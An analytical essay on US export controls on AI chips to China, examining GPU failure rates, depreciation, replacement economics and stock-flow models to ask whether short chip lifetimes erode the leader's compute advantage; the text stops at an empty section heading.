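# Do short chip lifetimes erode the compute advantage that export controls create?

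## What the controls restrict and what the question asks

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Allies including the Netherlands and Japan also restrict the machines. American officials give mainly military reasons for the controls. They are trying to limit China's compute, the capacity to perform the calculations used to train and run AI models.

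Owners replace AI chips within years, so a country that leads in chips has to keep making or buying new ones to stay ahead. Some people conclude that the controls delay a lagging country only briefly, because it can close the gap when the current chips come up for replacement. Others reply that the leader replaces its chips too. Judging between these views requires being clear about what the controls cover and what "catching up" would mean.

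### What an AI chip is, and why developers need so many

An AI chip is a processor specialised for the calculations AI models need, mostly multiplying and adding very large grids of numbers. It does many thousands of these calculations in parallel, while an ordinary processor works through a few instructions at a time. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best-known AI chips, called GPUs (graphics processing units) because the type was first used for video games. AMD, also American, sells a competing line. In China, Huawei designs the Ascend chips and Alibaba has the Zhenwu line.

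Designing a chip and making it are separate businesses. Nvidia designs chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company and the world's largest contract chipmaker, makes them. Generations of manufacturing technology are called process nodes and are labelled in nanometres. Later nodes have smaller numbers and fit more transistors, the switches that do the calculating, into the same area. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. A fast processor with slow memory is idle much of the time, so a country that wants to make its own AI chips has to be able to make both advanced memory and advanced processors.

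Developers buy these chips by the tens of thousands because a single chip is far too slow to train a large model. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, can perform at best about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If training a large model takes 10^26 operations and the chips achieve 40% of their peak speed, a single H100 would need about 8,000 years. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 29,000 of them wired together, plus more chips to run the model for its users. Analysts often add up different chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the rated performance of one H100.

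A country's or firm's installed stock is all the compute it has in service at a given time. Its flow is the new compute it adds in a year, by manufacture, purchase, rental or smuggling. An export licence governs the delivery of a chip, so American rules cannot switch off an H100 already running in Shanghai. Controls on chip sales therefore affect China's flow directly and its stock only gradually, as old chips leave service.

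### Chips, machines and rented compute

The controls apply to three things that people often conflate in public debate. The simplest is the finished chip that a Chinese company buys and installs in China.

Next come the equipment and components for making chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), set the original limits by type of factory. The Bureau, which writes export rules for the US Commerce Department, required licences for supplies to Chinese plants making any of the following:

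- processors with modern three-dimensional transistors at the 16 or 14 nanometre node or below;
- DRAM, the working memory from which manufacturers build HBM, at 18 nanometres or less;
- NAND, the memory used for storage, with 128 layers or more.

Under a "presumption of denial", officials would normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned plants, but they reviewed applications for plants owned by multinationals case by case. The same rules required Americans to get a licence before helping certain Chinese plants develop or produce chips.

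Chinese companies can also use Nvidia chips remotely. A company can rent time on chips in a Malaysian data centre, for example, and train its model over the internet without any chip crossing the Chinese border. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that such rentals could supply about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). Another route is smuggling, which is already illegal. Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on December 3, 2026 that computers containing Nvidia chips were reaching China this way (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

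Chips, chipmaking machines and rented compute differ in how long they last. A chip is part of China's stock of compute until its owner retires it. A chipmaking machine adds to China's supply of new chips for as long as it runs. Rented compute lasts as long as the contract, unless a government cuts it off sooner. An argument based on the short life of chips therefore doesn't, by itself, apply to the machines.

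### The chip rules, 2022 to 2026

The October 2022 package restricted equipment immediately, on October 7, and advanced chips two weeks later. The Bureau said it was concerned that China would use such chips for weapons, military planning and surveillance.

The 2022 rules identified advanced chips partly by interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which chips exchange data, so a designer could comply by slowing that connection without changing the processor. On October 17, 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the interconnect test and restricted any chip that exceeded either a limit on total performance or a new limit on performance density, which is performance relative to the chip's area (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2023). The law firm Baker McKenzie told its clients that the changes were meant to stop buyers from assembling many smaller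 chips to match one restricted chip. The 2023 package also covered the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, restricted more types of chipmaking equipment, and asked for public comments on the risks of cloud computing, though the Bureau took another three years to act on those risks.

The later rules also use the performance measure from 2023, total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100's TPP is about 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800.

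Nvidia answered the tighter rules with the H20, a product line "explicitly designed to comply with previous US curbs", according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025). On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth, as the company disclosed in a securities filing. Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Five days later they said the requirement would last indefinitely, and Nvidia announced charges of $5.5 billion, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. That July the government reversed itself and told Nvidia that it would grant the licences.

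A larger relaxation followed on December 8, 2025, when President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a chip with the H100's processing speed and more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into law on January 15, 2026, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP and below a memory bandwidth limit. Sellers had to certify that the exports would not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American customers, and that the Chinese buyer would screen its remote users. They also had to limit total shipments of each product to China to half the amount shipped to customers in the United States.

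While that cap holds, licensed purchases alone cannot give China as much computing power as the United States, however old either country's existing chips are. The cap also tightens over time, because American customers who move to newer chips stop adding to the H200 total from which the Chinese allowance is calculated. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it intended the conditions to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, also gave a commercial reason in the Bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), saying that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry.

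Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) noted that case-by-case review applied only to chips tested in an American laboratory and then exported from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips bound for China had to enter the United States first, where they incurred a 25% tariff.

In practice, Beijing did much of the restricting. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but that the Chinese government then limited imports to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. By November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to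 China in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17, it said it had stopped shipping them, but gave no reason.

The government also restricted rented compute the same week. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" compute to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres already providing this service have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Systems that recommend products or posts to users are exempt. The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil,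 where officials see a high risk of diversion, but exempts American companies operating there if the seller reports the shipments. It also further limits how chip designers in restricted countries can get advanced chips from foreign factories.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million TPP, at one data centre or across several linked ones. That is about 760 H100s, far fewer than the 29,000 in the training example above. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), officials said the rule was meant to bring remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipments. ABC News reported that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably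 affect the training schedule for the company's next models. The rule is interim and the Bureau is taking comments until January 19, 2027, so the text could still change.

The rules have mostly tightened over four years, with some real reversals. A chip that stays in service for several years can outlast more than one version of American policy.

### The erosion argument and the reply

The case that short chip lifetimes undo the controls runs as follows.

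1. AI chips go out of date within a few years.
2. A lead in installed chips therefore expires within a few years.
3. At each replacement, everyone starts afresh.
4. So a latecomer, a country that enters after others have established a lead, can draw level at the next replacement.

This argument is partly right. If old chips are of little use, a country that bought heavily in 2023 gets little from those purchases in 2028, and a country that missed out in 2023 has lost less than it seemed. Railways and dams, by contrast, benefit an early builder for generations.

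The argument that "everyone starts afresh" requires everyone to be equally able to get new chips, but short lifetimes imply only that nobody can keep relying on old chips. Companies also buy and retire chips every year rather than replacing them all at once, so the leader is already installing the next generation while the latecomer waits for the previous one to expire.

The opposing argument starts from the same fact about chips.

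1. The leader renews its chips too.
2. When chips last only a few years, a country's stock is little more than its flow over those years.
3. The controls restrict China's flow, and also the machines and components with which China could enlarge it.
4. So short lifetimes preserve the gap, and may even widen it, because the chips that China bought before the controls, or obtained in spite of them, go out of date as well.

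This is the better argument as it stands, but it depends on three assumptions. The first is that the leader keeps spending, because it has to replace its chips every few years and its lead could shrink if investment slumped. The second is that the controls hold, and the US government loosened them in January 2026 before tightening them in November. The third is that China remains unable to make enough good chips for itself, which the Chinese government is working hard to change. If any of these assumptions fails, short lifetimes help the latecomer catch up faster, because the leader has no large stock of long-lasting chips to protect its lead.

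Both sides can accept that fast chip turnover makes past purchases matter less and current supply matter more. They disagree about who will control the supply in five or ten years. Data on chip lifetimes cannot settle that, because it depends on factories, machines, skills and licences, and on how quickly those turn over.

### What counts as an advantage

The answer may also depend on what "advantage" means. It can mean a larger installed stock of chips, which lets a country train and run more AI at once. Ageing erodes that stock, and only new chips can restore it. "Advantage" can also mean a larger flow of new chips. That flow doesn't shrink when existing chips wear out, but it does shrink if the leader buys or makes fewer chips, and it matters less as a lead if the rival's purchases or output grow faster.

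Having better chips is a separate advantage from having more of them. A country may install as many chips as its rival and still get less computing from each one, or pay more for electricity to do the same work. When a latecomer replaces its chips, it can buy only what the controls let it obtain, which may be a generation or more behind the best chips made. Using more chips can make up for part of this gap, as the Bureau recognised in 2023 when it acted against clusters of smaller chips.

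Most people who care about the controls ultimately care about better models, the outcome least closely tied to chip lifetimes. Model quality depends on data, algorithms and skilled researchers as well as compute, so a rival with far fewer chips could build a model nearly as good. A trained model also keeps working after its developer scraps the chips that trained it, and the developer keeps what it learned along the way. A country could therefore lose its lead in chips but keep some of the models and knowledge it gained from that lead.

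## How long AI chips stay useful

The argument that short chip lifetimes erode the compute advantage from export controls starts with the claim that AI chips go out of date within a few years. This may mean that the chips break, that their owners write them off in the accounts, or that newer chips make them not worth running. These three lifetimes can differ by years, and a country's installed stock shrinks only when chips leave service.

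### How often chips fail

A widely repeated estimate is that data-centre GPUs last one to three years under heavy use. It comes from a 2024 social media post in which an investor quoted an unnamed AI architect at Alphabet, Google's parent company. The architect gave an impression without any failure counts. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* spread the claim but said it could not verify who the architect was. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, the blogger Sean Goedecke traced the quotation to what looks like a paid interview for investors, a business that rewards confident answers.

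*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) reports chip replacements on Delta, a supercomputer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Delta's operators replaced 4 of its 448 A100s, the Nvidia generation before the H100, over 895 days, or about 0.4% a year. They replaced 2 of its 608 H100s over 146 days, or about 0.8% a year. With only two replacements, the true H100 rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.1% and 3% a year. A company training large models would also work its chips harder than Delta did, where average utilisation was 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s.

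Delta's chips had many faults that did not require replacing them. The A100s alone logged 14,821 critical errors. An error often crashes the running program, and operators then reset the chip or restart the server and resume using it. One H100 memory error took a server offline for 19 hours. These chips also have spare rows of memory, and a reset replaces a faulty row with a spare. Delta's operators replaced the two H100s after that repair failed.

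The best-known figures on AI chip reliability, from the training of Meta's Llama 3 model, count interruptions rather than dead chips. Meta used 16,384 H100s and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, attributing 148 to the GPUs and 72 to their memory. TrendForce, a market research firm, relayed a calculation that about 9% of the chips would fail in a year at this rate, and 27% in three years. The calculation treats all 220 GPU and memory interruptions, or about 1,490 a year, as lost chips. The 9% is more of an upper bound than an estimate, because a large training run can stop when a single chip stops responding, even if a restart revives that chip. Applying the same method to Delta's error log would imply that each A100 dies about 13 times a year, although errors are a looser category than interruptions.

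GPUs can still fail in large numbers. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran the Titan supercomputer from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 Nvidia GPUs of an older generation. At first, about one GPU failed a week. Failures began to climb in July 2015, and at the peak Titan lost an average of 12 servers a day, each holding one GPU. Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues (2018), in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*, report that the cause was a manufacturing fault in the card that carries the chip, not in the chip itself. By July 2017, Oak Ridge had replaced 9,500 GPUs, including some working ones that Nvidia expected to fail. Zimmer and colleagues put failures after the replacement at one a day among the 9,500 newer GPUs and five a day among the 9,188 older ones, or roughly 4% and 20% a year.

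*GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov et al., 2020) published the failure records for Oak Ridge's Titan GPUs. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong et al., 2023) later reanalysed them. Of the 19,319 GPUs installed before 2016, 4,220 (22%) failed, with a cluster of failures at around three and a half years. The rest had not failed when their records ended. Cooling made a large difference. Goedecke reads the published survival curves as showing that more than 95% of the GPUs in the coolest part of each cabinet lasted three years, and that more than 90% of those in the best positions lasted six.

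Oak Ridge's next machine, Summit, used 27,756 V100s, the generation before the A100. *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale* (Oles, Schmedding and colleagues, 2024) examined its memory errors from January 2020 to May 2022 and found 295 double-bit errors, which the chip can detect but not correct, on 112 GPUs. The monthly count did not rise as the machine aged, so these errors show no sign of V100 memory wearing out. Thirty-three GPUs had more than one such error, and Oak Ridge decommissioned 11 of them. It may have removed more GPUs for other faults, so these numbers don't give a replacement rate.

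Heavy use doesn't seem to bring the lifetime down to three years either. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) reports that France's Jean Zay supercomputer uses its GPUs intensively for five to six years, keeping them busy 85% to 94% of the time, then moves them to lighter work for several more. Without a defect like Titan's, probably at most a few per cent of chips fail each year. At 3% a year, 86% would still work after five years.

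### What the accounts assume

Companies spread the cost of a chip over the years they expect to use it, a practice called depreciation. A $30,000 chip adds $5,000 a year to a company's expenses on a six-year schedule and $10,000 on a three-year one. The longer schedule raises the profit the company reports today, though the company spends the same cash either way.

The large cloud companies assume that AI chips stay useful for five or six years. In November 2025, Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, accused them of understating depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, given that Nvidia now releases a new design roughly every year. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, replied that its oldest A100s were still running at full utilisation (Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*).

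Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, made a more detailed case in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*. Nvidia had argued in its defence that chips no longer good enough for training are then used to run models and later for general scientific computing. Kshirsagar accepted the logic but doubted that there were enough buyers. Nvidia was selling more than $115 billion of data-centre products a year, far more than the market for used chips could absorb. Buyers also need power, cooling and expertise, and most of the firms that have these are trying to sell used chips themselves.

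Kshirsagar then used rental prices as a test. An H100 rented for over $8 an hour at its peak, but by December 17, 2025 it rented for $2.10 and an A100 for $1.35. Kshirsagar concluded that rents had dropped to operating costs plus a small margin, which looks too pessimistic. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Even if the server and cooling double that, electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour costs 14 cents an hour. Staff, space and networking add to this, but $2.10 should still leave a good deal to put towards the cost of the chip.

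The worry about a glut is harder to dismiss, but the dispute is about whether chips will earn back what their owners paid, and a chip that doesn't can still compute for years. If Burry is right, shareholders have been misled about profits, but the number of installed chips is the same. The effect on future purchases could be more serious. Investors who lose money on one generation of chips may pay for less of the next, which would weaken the assumption that the leader keeps spending. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) lists short reinvestment cycles and uncertain demand for AI among the medium-term risks to the American economy.

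### When a working chip is worth switching off

An owner with spare power and space should run an old chip for as long as it earns more than its electricity and upkeep cost. The purchase price doesn't matter because the owner has already paid it. When power is scarce, the old chip also has to earn enough to justify drawing power that a newer chip could use.

Suppose a data centre has 1,000 kilowatts of power and cannot get more. It holds 1,000 old chips. Each uses 1 kilowatt, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, and does 1 unit of work an hour. A new chip uses 2 kilowatts and does 6 units an hour, so the data centre could power 500 new chips instead. Customers pay $1 per unit of work, and electricity costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour.

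| | 1,000 old chips | 500 new chips |
|---|---|---|
| Work per hour | 1,000 units | 3,000 units |
| Revenue per hour | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Electricity per hour | $100 | $100 |
| Left over per year | $7.9 million | $25.4 million |

At $60,000 each, the new chips cost $30 million, or $6 million a year over five years. They bring in an extra $17.5 million a year, so the owner should replace the old chips, even though those still work and earn ten times the cost of their electricity.

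More generally, replacement pays when

p × (n − o) > c

where p is a year's revenue from doing one unit of work every hour, n and o are the units of work per kilowatt from new and old chips, and c is the yearly cost of new chips per kilowatt. Here the left side is $8,760 × (3 − 1) = $17,520 and the right side is $6,000. Electricity drops out because either set of chips uses all the power available.

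The same rule explains why an owner might keep old chips running. If customers paid only 30 cents per unit, the left side would fall to $5,256 and the owner would keep the old chips. If Nvidia could deliver only 100 new chips, they would replace 200 old ones and the other 800 would stay in use. An older building may also lack the cooling and dense power supply that new servers need, and the cost of rebuilding it adds to c.

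An old chip's economic lifetime is shorter when power is scarce and longer when new chips are scarce. Kshirsagar stressed the effect of scarce power, arguing that the H100 would become uneconomic in a power-limited data centre once Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, was plentiful. The argument depends on that supply, because owners cannot replace their H100s with chips they cannot buy.

### How fast newer chips improve

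The gap between n and o depends on the pace of chip design. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) measured that pace for chips Nvidia released between the mid-2000s and 2025.

| Feature | Time to double |
|---|---|
| Speed on 16-bit numbers | 1.43 years |
| Speed on 32-bit numbers | 1.67 years |
| Memory size and bandwidth | 3.3 to 3.4 years |
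| Price at release | 5 years |
| Power consumption | 15 years |

Together, these trends mean that 16-bit work per watt doubles about every 1.6 years, and work per dollar about every two years. A new chip is about 11 times as fast as one released five years earlier and does about nine times as much work per watt. An owner short of power therefore has a strong reason to replace a five-year-old chip, if replacements are available.

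Memory becomes outdated more slowly. Its bandwidth, the rate at which it supplies data to the processor, rises less than threefold in five years. Bandwidth often limits how fast a chip runs a trained model for users, so an old chip can remain competitive at that work after it has become a poor choice for training, if the model fits in its memory.

Some published comparisons make old chips look worse than this. Kshirsagar cited an index that rated Blackwell chips as roughly 25 times more efficient, while the long-run trend implies a gain of about 2.5 times over the two years between the H100 and Blackwell. Del Sozzo and colleagues warn that popular measures of GPU progress exaggerate the improvement by mixing 16-bit speeds on older chips with 4-bit speeds on newer ones. The 25-fold figure may come from such a comparison. If so, it is relevant only to customers whose models run well on 4-bit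 numbers.

### Falling resale prices and rising rents

AI chips lose most of their resale value as they age. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a cluster of 128 old V100s, built from second-hand parts, for a year and tracked chip prices on eBay. A 16-gigabyte V100 cost $10,000 at its release in 2018 and $60 in March 2026. The price of a 40-gigabyte A100 fell from $12,000 in 2020 to $1,900. For both chips, the rate of decline increased with age. Prices also depend heavily on the version. Cao and colleagues elsewhere list a second-hand A100 at $5,800, probably the model with twice the memory.

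Electricity costs explain much of the collapse in the V100's price. The card draws up to 300 watts, so a year of continuous use at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour costs about $260, more than four times the price of the card. Large models also don't fit on one card. Cao and colleagues had to spread a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) across as many as 80 V100s to run it. They estimate that, on an average electricity grid, old hardware can cause over 40 times the carbon emissions of current hardware for each piece of text such a model produces. Their cluster makes financial sense only where electricity is cheap.

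Rents for older chips recovered in 2026. In August, the chip-rental company CoreWeave said it had signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029. Its chief executive, Mike Intrator, told investors that prices for earlier generations were "at or above where it was years ago", as Tom's Hardware reported. CoreWeave has an interest in promoting this view, but a signed contract is better evidence than a forecast. The chief executive of Amazon's cloud business also said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server, according to Goedecke.

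The A100 contract shows that a customer expects a chip design introduced in 2020 to be worth paying for in 2029. It does not prove that individual chips last nine years. Nvidia kept making the A100 until 2024, so some of CoreWeave's may be only five years old in 2029.

Even at the low rents of December 2025, an A100 rented around the clock would have brought in about $11,800 a year, six times what the 40-gigabyte card fetched on eBay three months later. The gap is possible because a renter gets a working chip in a data centre, with power, cooling, a fast network and maintenance staff. Someone who buys a loose card has to find all of that, and often a server built for that type of card. When data-centre space is scarce, most of the rent pays for the space. Companies with free space would rather fill it with new chips, so few bid for loose old ones, and the price can fall further when a large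 owner sells thousands at once. Meanwhile, customers who can't get enough new chips bid up the rent on old ones that are already installed.

Resale prices are a poor guide to how long chips stay in service. Rental prices are a better guide, but they can fall again. If Nvidia and its suppliers catch up with demand, customers will have less reason to rent A100s, and owners will want to use the electricity for newer chips.

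The export controls create a lasting shortage of this kind in China. A Chinese company that can't buy the newest chips gains less from switching off its A100s than an American company would, so it will probably keep them longer and use more electricity for the same work. This slightly weakens the reply to the erosion argument, because the chips China bought before the controls may leave service more slowly than the same chips in the United States.

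### A range of retirement rates

If chips stay in use for an average of L years, owners retire about 1/L of them each year. The evidence supports an annual retirement rate of 10% to 33%.

| Average service | Retired each year | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 33% | Cao and colleagues' figure for a typical first deployment |
| 5 years | 20% | Cloud companies' depreciation schedules; intensive use at Jean Zay |
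| 10 years | 10% | Jean Zay's total planned use; demand for A100s into 2029 |

The 20% rate is a reasonable middle value, though the 2026 rental market suggests that the actual rate is currently lower. The 33% rate suits a single company better than a country, because a company that sells its chips after three years no longer has them, but the buyer may run them for several more, as Cao and colleagues did. All three rates include chips that fail. Most chips in a fast-growing stock are young, so for some years owners may retire a smaller fraction than these rates imply.

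If 20% of chips fail each year, about a third of those a country installs today would still be running in five years, and if 10% fail each year, nearly 60% would be. But if Nvidia's past pace continues, a new chip will by then do about 11 times as much 16-bit work as one installed today, so even that 60% would add only about 5% to the compute of the same number of new chips.

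## How chip retirement and growing output set the size of a compute gap

A country can retire a fifth of its chips every year and still have more compute each year than the last. Suppose it has 1 million H100-equivalents in service and adds 500,000 a year. In the first year it retires 200,000 and ends with 1.3 million. In the second it retires 260,000 and ends with 1.54 million. The stock keeps growing, but more slowly each year, and approaches 2.5 million, because at that size the country would retire 500,000 a year, as many as it adds.

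The general rule is

dK/dt = F − δK

where K is the installed stock, F is the flow of new compute per year, δ (delta) is the retirement rate, and dK/dt is the speed at which the stock grows. Most of the examples below use a δ of 0.1 (ten years of service on average) or 0.3 (a little over three years), which are near the two ends of the plausible range.

*GATE* (2025), a model of AI's economic effects from the research group Epoch AI, uses the same equation with a δ of about 0.3. It cites the Titan supercomputer's failure records, which are weak support because of Titan's manufacturing fault. But the 0.3 also covers chips that owners retire because better ones exist, so it is defensible as a high estimate.

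The world's output of AI chips is growing, so F isn't constant. If the flow grows at a steady rate g, reaching F(0)e^(gt) after t years, then

K(t) = K(0)e^(−δt) + F(0)(e^(gt) − e^(−δt))/(g + δ)

The first term is what remains of the chips in service at the start. The second is the compute added since then that is still in service. The first term shrinks while the second grows, so after a few years the stock is close to the current flow divided by (g + δ).

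If two countries' flows grow at the same rate and their chips last equally long, each country's stock settles at its flow divided by the same number. The ratio of their stocks therefore settles at the ratio of their flows. A leader that adds ten times as much compute each year ends up with ten times the stock, whether chips last three years or thirty. The erosion argument is right that the countries' initial stocks eventually stop affecting this ratio, but the latecomer catches up only if its flow is as large as the leader's.

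### Growth matters more than lifetimes

Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT set off a surge in demand for Nvidia's new H100. Growth may have slowed further since, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* gave an earlier figure of 3.3-fold a year, but that is for total capacity since 2022 and so includes the 2023 surge. With growth of 2.5-fold a year, g is ln 2.5, or about 0.92.

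Chip companies rarely publish how many AI chips they sell. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates Nvidia's and AMD's sales by dividing their AI chip revenue by estimated prices, and Huawei's by combining other analysts' estimates. Most of these figures could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. An error of the same proportion every year would not affect the estimated growth rate.

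Once a country's stock has settled at F/(g + δ), a share e^(−(g + δ)t) of it was already in service t years earlier. This share, called the weight of the inherited stock, halves every ln 2/(g + δ) years.

| Growth of the flow | Chips never retire | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 9 months | 8 months | 7 months |
| 1.3-fold a year | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 1.2 years |
| None | Never halves | 6.9 years | 2.3 years |

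At the current rate of growth, chip lifetimes make little difference to the compute gap. Even if every chip ran forever, an inherited lead would halve relative to the total stock in nine months, because output doubles in that time. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, to about 20 million H100-equivalents sold, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old even before counting retirements.

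The next replacement cycle is unlikely to close the gap, because most new chips currently add to the total stock instead of replacing retired ones. Replacements account for δ/(g + δ) of new compute, which is 25% if δ is 0.3 and 10% if δ is 0.1.

An invented example separates the effect of retirement from the effect of growth. A leader has 10 million H100-equivalents and a latecomer has 2 million, but the latecomer has just matched the leader's flow of 5 million a year. Three years later, the leader's stock is larger than the latecomer's by these factors:

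| | Chips never retire | δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both flows grow 2.5-fold a year | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| Both flows stay flat | 1.47 | 1.30 |

The fivefold lead shrinks quickly in all four cases because the flows are equal, but export controls are meant to keep them unequal. If both countries instead start with 10 million, but the leader's flow is 10 million a year and the latecomer's is 1 million, both growing 2.5-fold a year, then after three years the leader has 6.5 times as much compute if chips never retire and 7.8 times as much if δ is 0.3. Retirement pulls the ratio of stocks towards the ratio of flows, so short lifetimes can help either country, and in this case they widen the leader's advantage.

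The equation treats chips of every age as equally likely to leave service, which probably exaggerates the effect of retirement. With a δ of 0.3 and the current growth rate, a country's stock is 25% smaller than it would be if chips lasted forever. If every chip instead lasted exactly three years and four months, the stock would be only about 5% smaller, because few chips in a fast-growing stock are that old.

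Slow installation can reduce a country's running compute as much as short chip lifetimes do. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running if chips take three months to install, and about 12 million if they take six.

### What happens when growth slows

Chip lifetimes matter more when growth is slow, and growth this fast can't last forever. In June 2026, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Total spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's output.

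Growth in compute comes partly from higher spending and partly from better chips. Epoch AI estimates that the large cloud companies' capital spending is growing about 70% a year and that compute per dollar is improving about 30% a year, so the compute they buy grows 2.2-fold annually. If spending stopped rising, the same money would still buy about 1.3 times as much compute each year, and an inherited lead would count for half as much in one to three years. For yearly compute purchases to stay flat, spending would have to fall by about 23% a year, or chips would have to stop improving while spending held steady.

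Even if a leader's output stopped growing, its stock of compute would keep growing for some time. After 2.5-fold annual growth, with an annual retirement rate (δ) of 0.3, the stock equals only about 0.8 years of current output. If output then stayed flat, the stock would climb towards 1/δ, or 3.3 years of output, about four times its starting size. With a δ of 0.1, it would grow about tenfold. The stock would shrink immediately only if output fell by more than 75% with a δ of 0.3, or more than 90% with a δ of 0.1. Short lifetimes expose the leader to a slump in investment, but only a severe slump would reduce its compute. The leader is more likely to lose its lead because its output levels off while the latecomer's keeps growing.

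### How long catching up would take

Let R be the leader's flow divided by the latecomer's, and let the leader's flow grow at rate g₁ and the latecomer's at a faster rate g₂. The latecomer gains on the leader by a factor of e^(g₂ − g₁) every year. The flows are equal when these gains multiply to R, which takes

T = ln(R)/(g₂ − g₁) years

The retirement rate doesn't appear in this formula at all.

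The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that, under generous assumptions, Huawei would produce about 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, which makes a 25-fold gap a useful case.

| Latecomer's yearly growth factor, relative to the leader's | 10-fold gap closes in | 25-fold gap closes in |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 24 years | 34 years |
| 1.25 times | 10 years | 14 years |
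| 1.5 times | 6 years | 8 years |
| 2 times | 3 years | 5 years |

Rapid growth isn't enough to close a compute gap if the leader is growing rapidly too. You et al. estimate that between 2024 and 2025, Huawei's output of compute nearly tripled while the world's new installations grew 2.7-fold.

Catching up in eight years would also require the latecomer to build far more chips. If the leader's flow grew 2.5-fold a year throughout, the latecomer's would have to grow 3.75-fold a year and would end up about 36,000 times its original size, which nobody could pay for. If the leader's growth slowed to 1.3-fold a year, the latecomer's flow would have to grow 1.95-fold a year and would end up about 200 times its original size. That is still an enormous expansion, but it is far more feasible.

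If the leader's flow stopped growing while the latecomer's kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the 25-fold gap in flows would close in three and a half years. The stocks would become equal later, after about 4.8 years if δ is 0.3 and 5.2 years if δ is 0.1. So even in this case, shorter chip lifetimes would let the latecomer catch up only about five months sooner.

Expanding faster than a rival is also expensive. In *GATE*, the cost of adding compute rises more than quadratically with the speed of expansion, partly because a chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to build and depends on specialised equipment. The formula measures speed relative to the existing stock, so it gives a small country no cost advantage for starting small. In practice, a small country might be able to expand more cheaply than the formula implies, because a country with two suitable factories can double its output by building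 just two more, if it can obtain the machines.

### When imports stop

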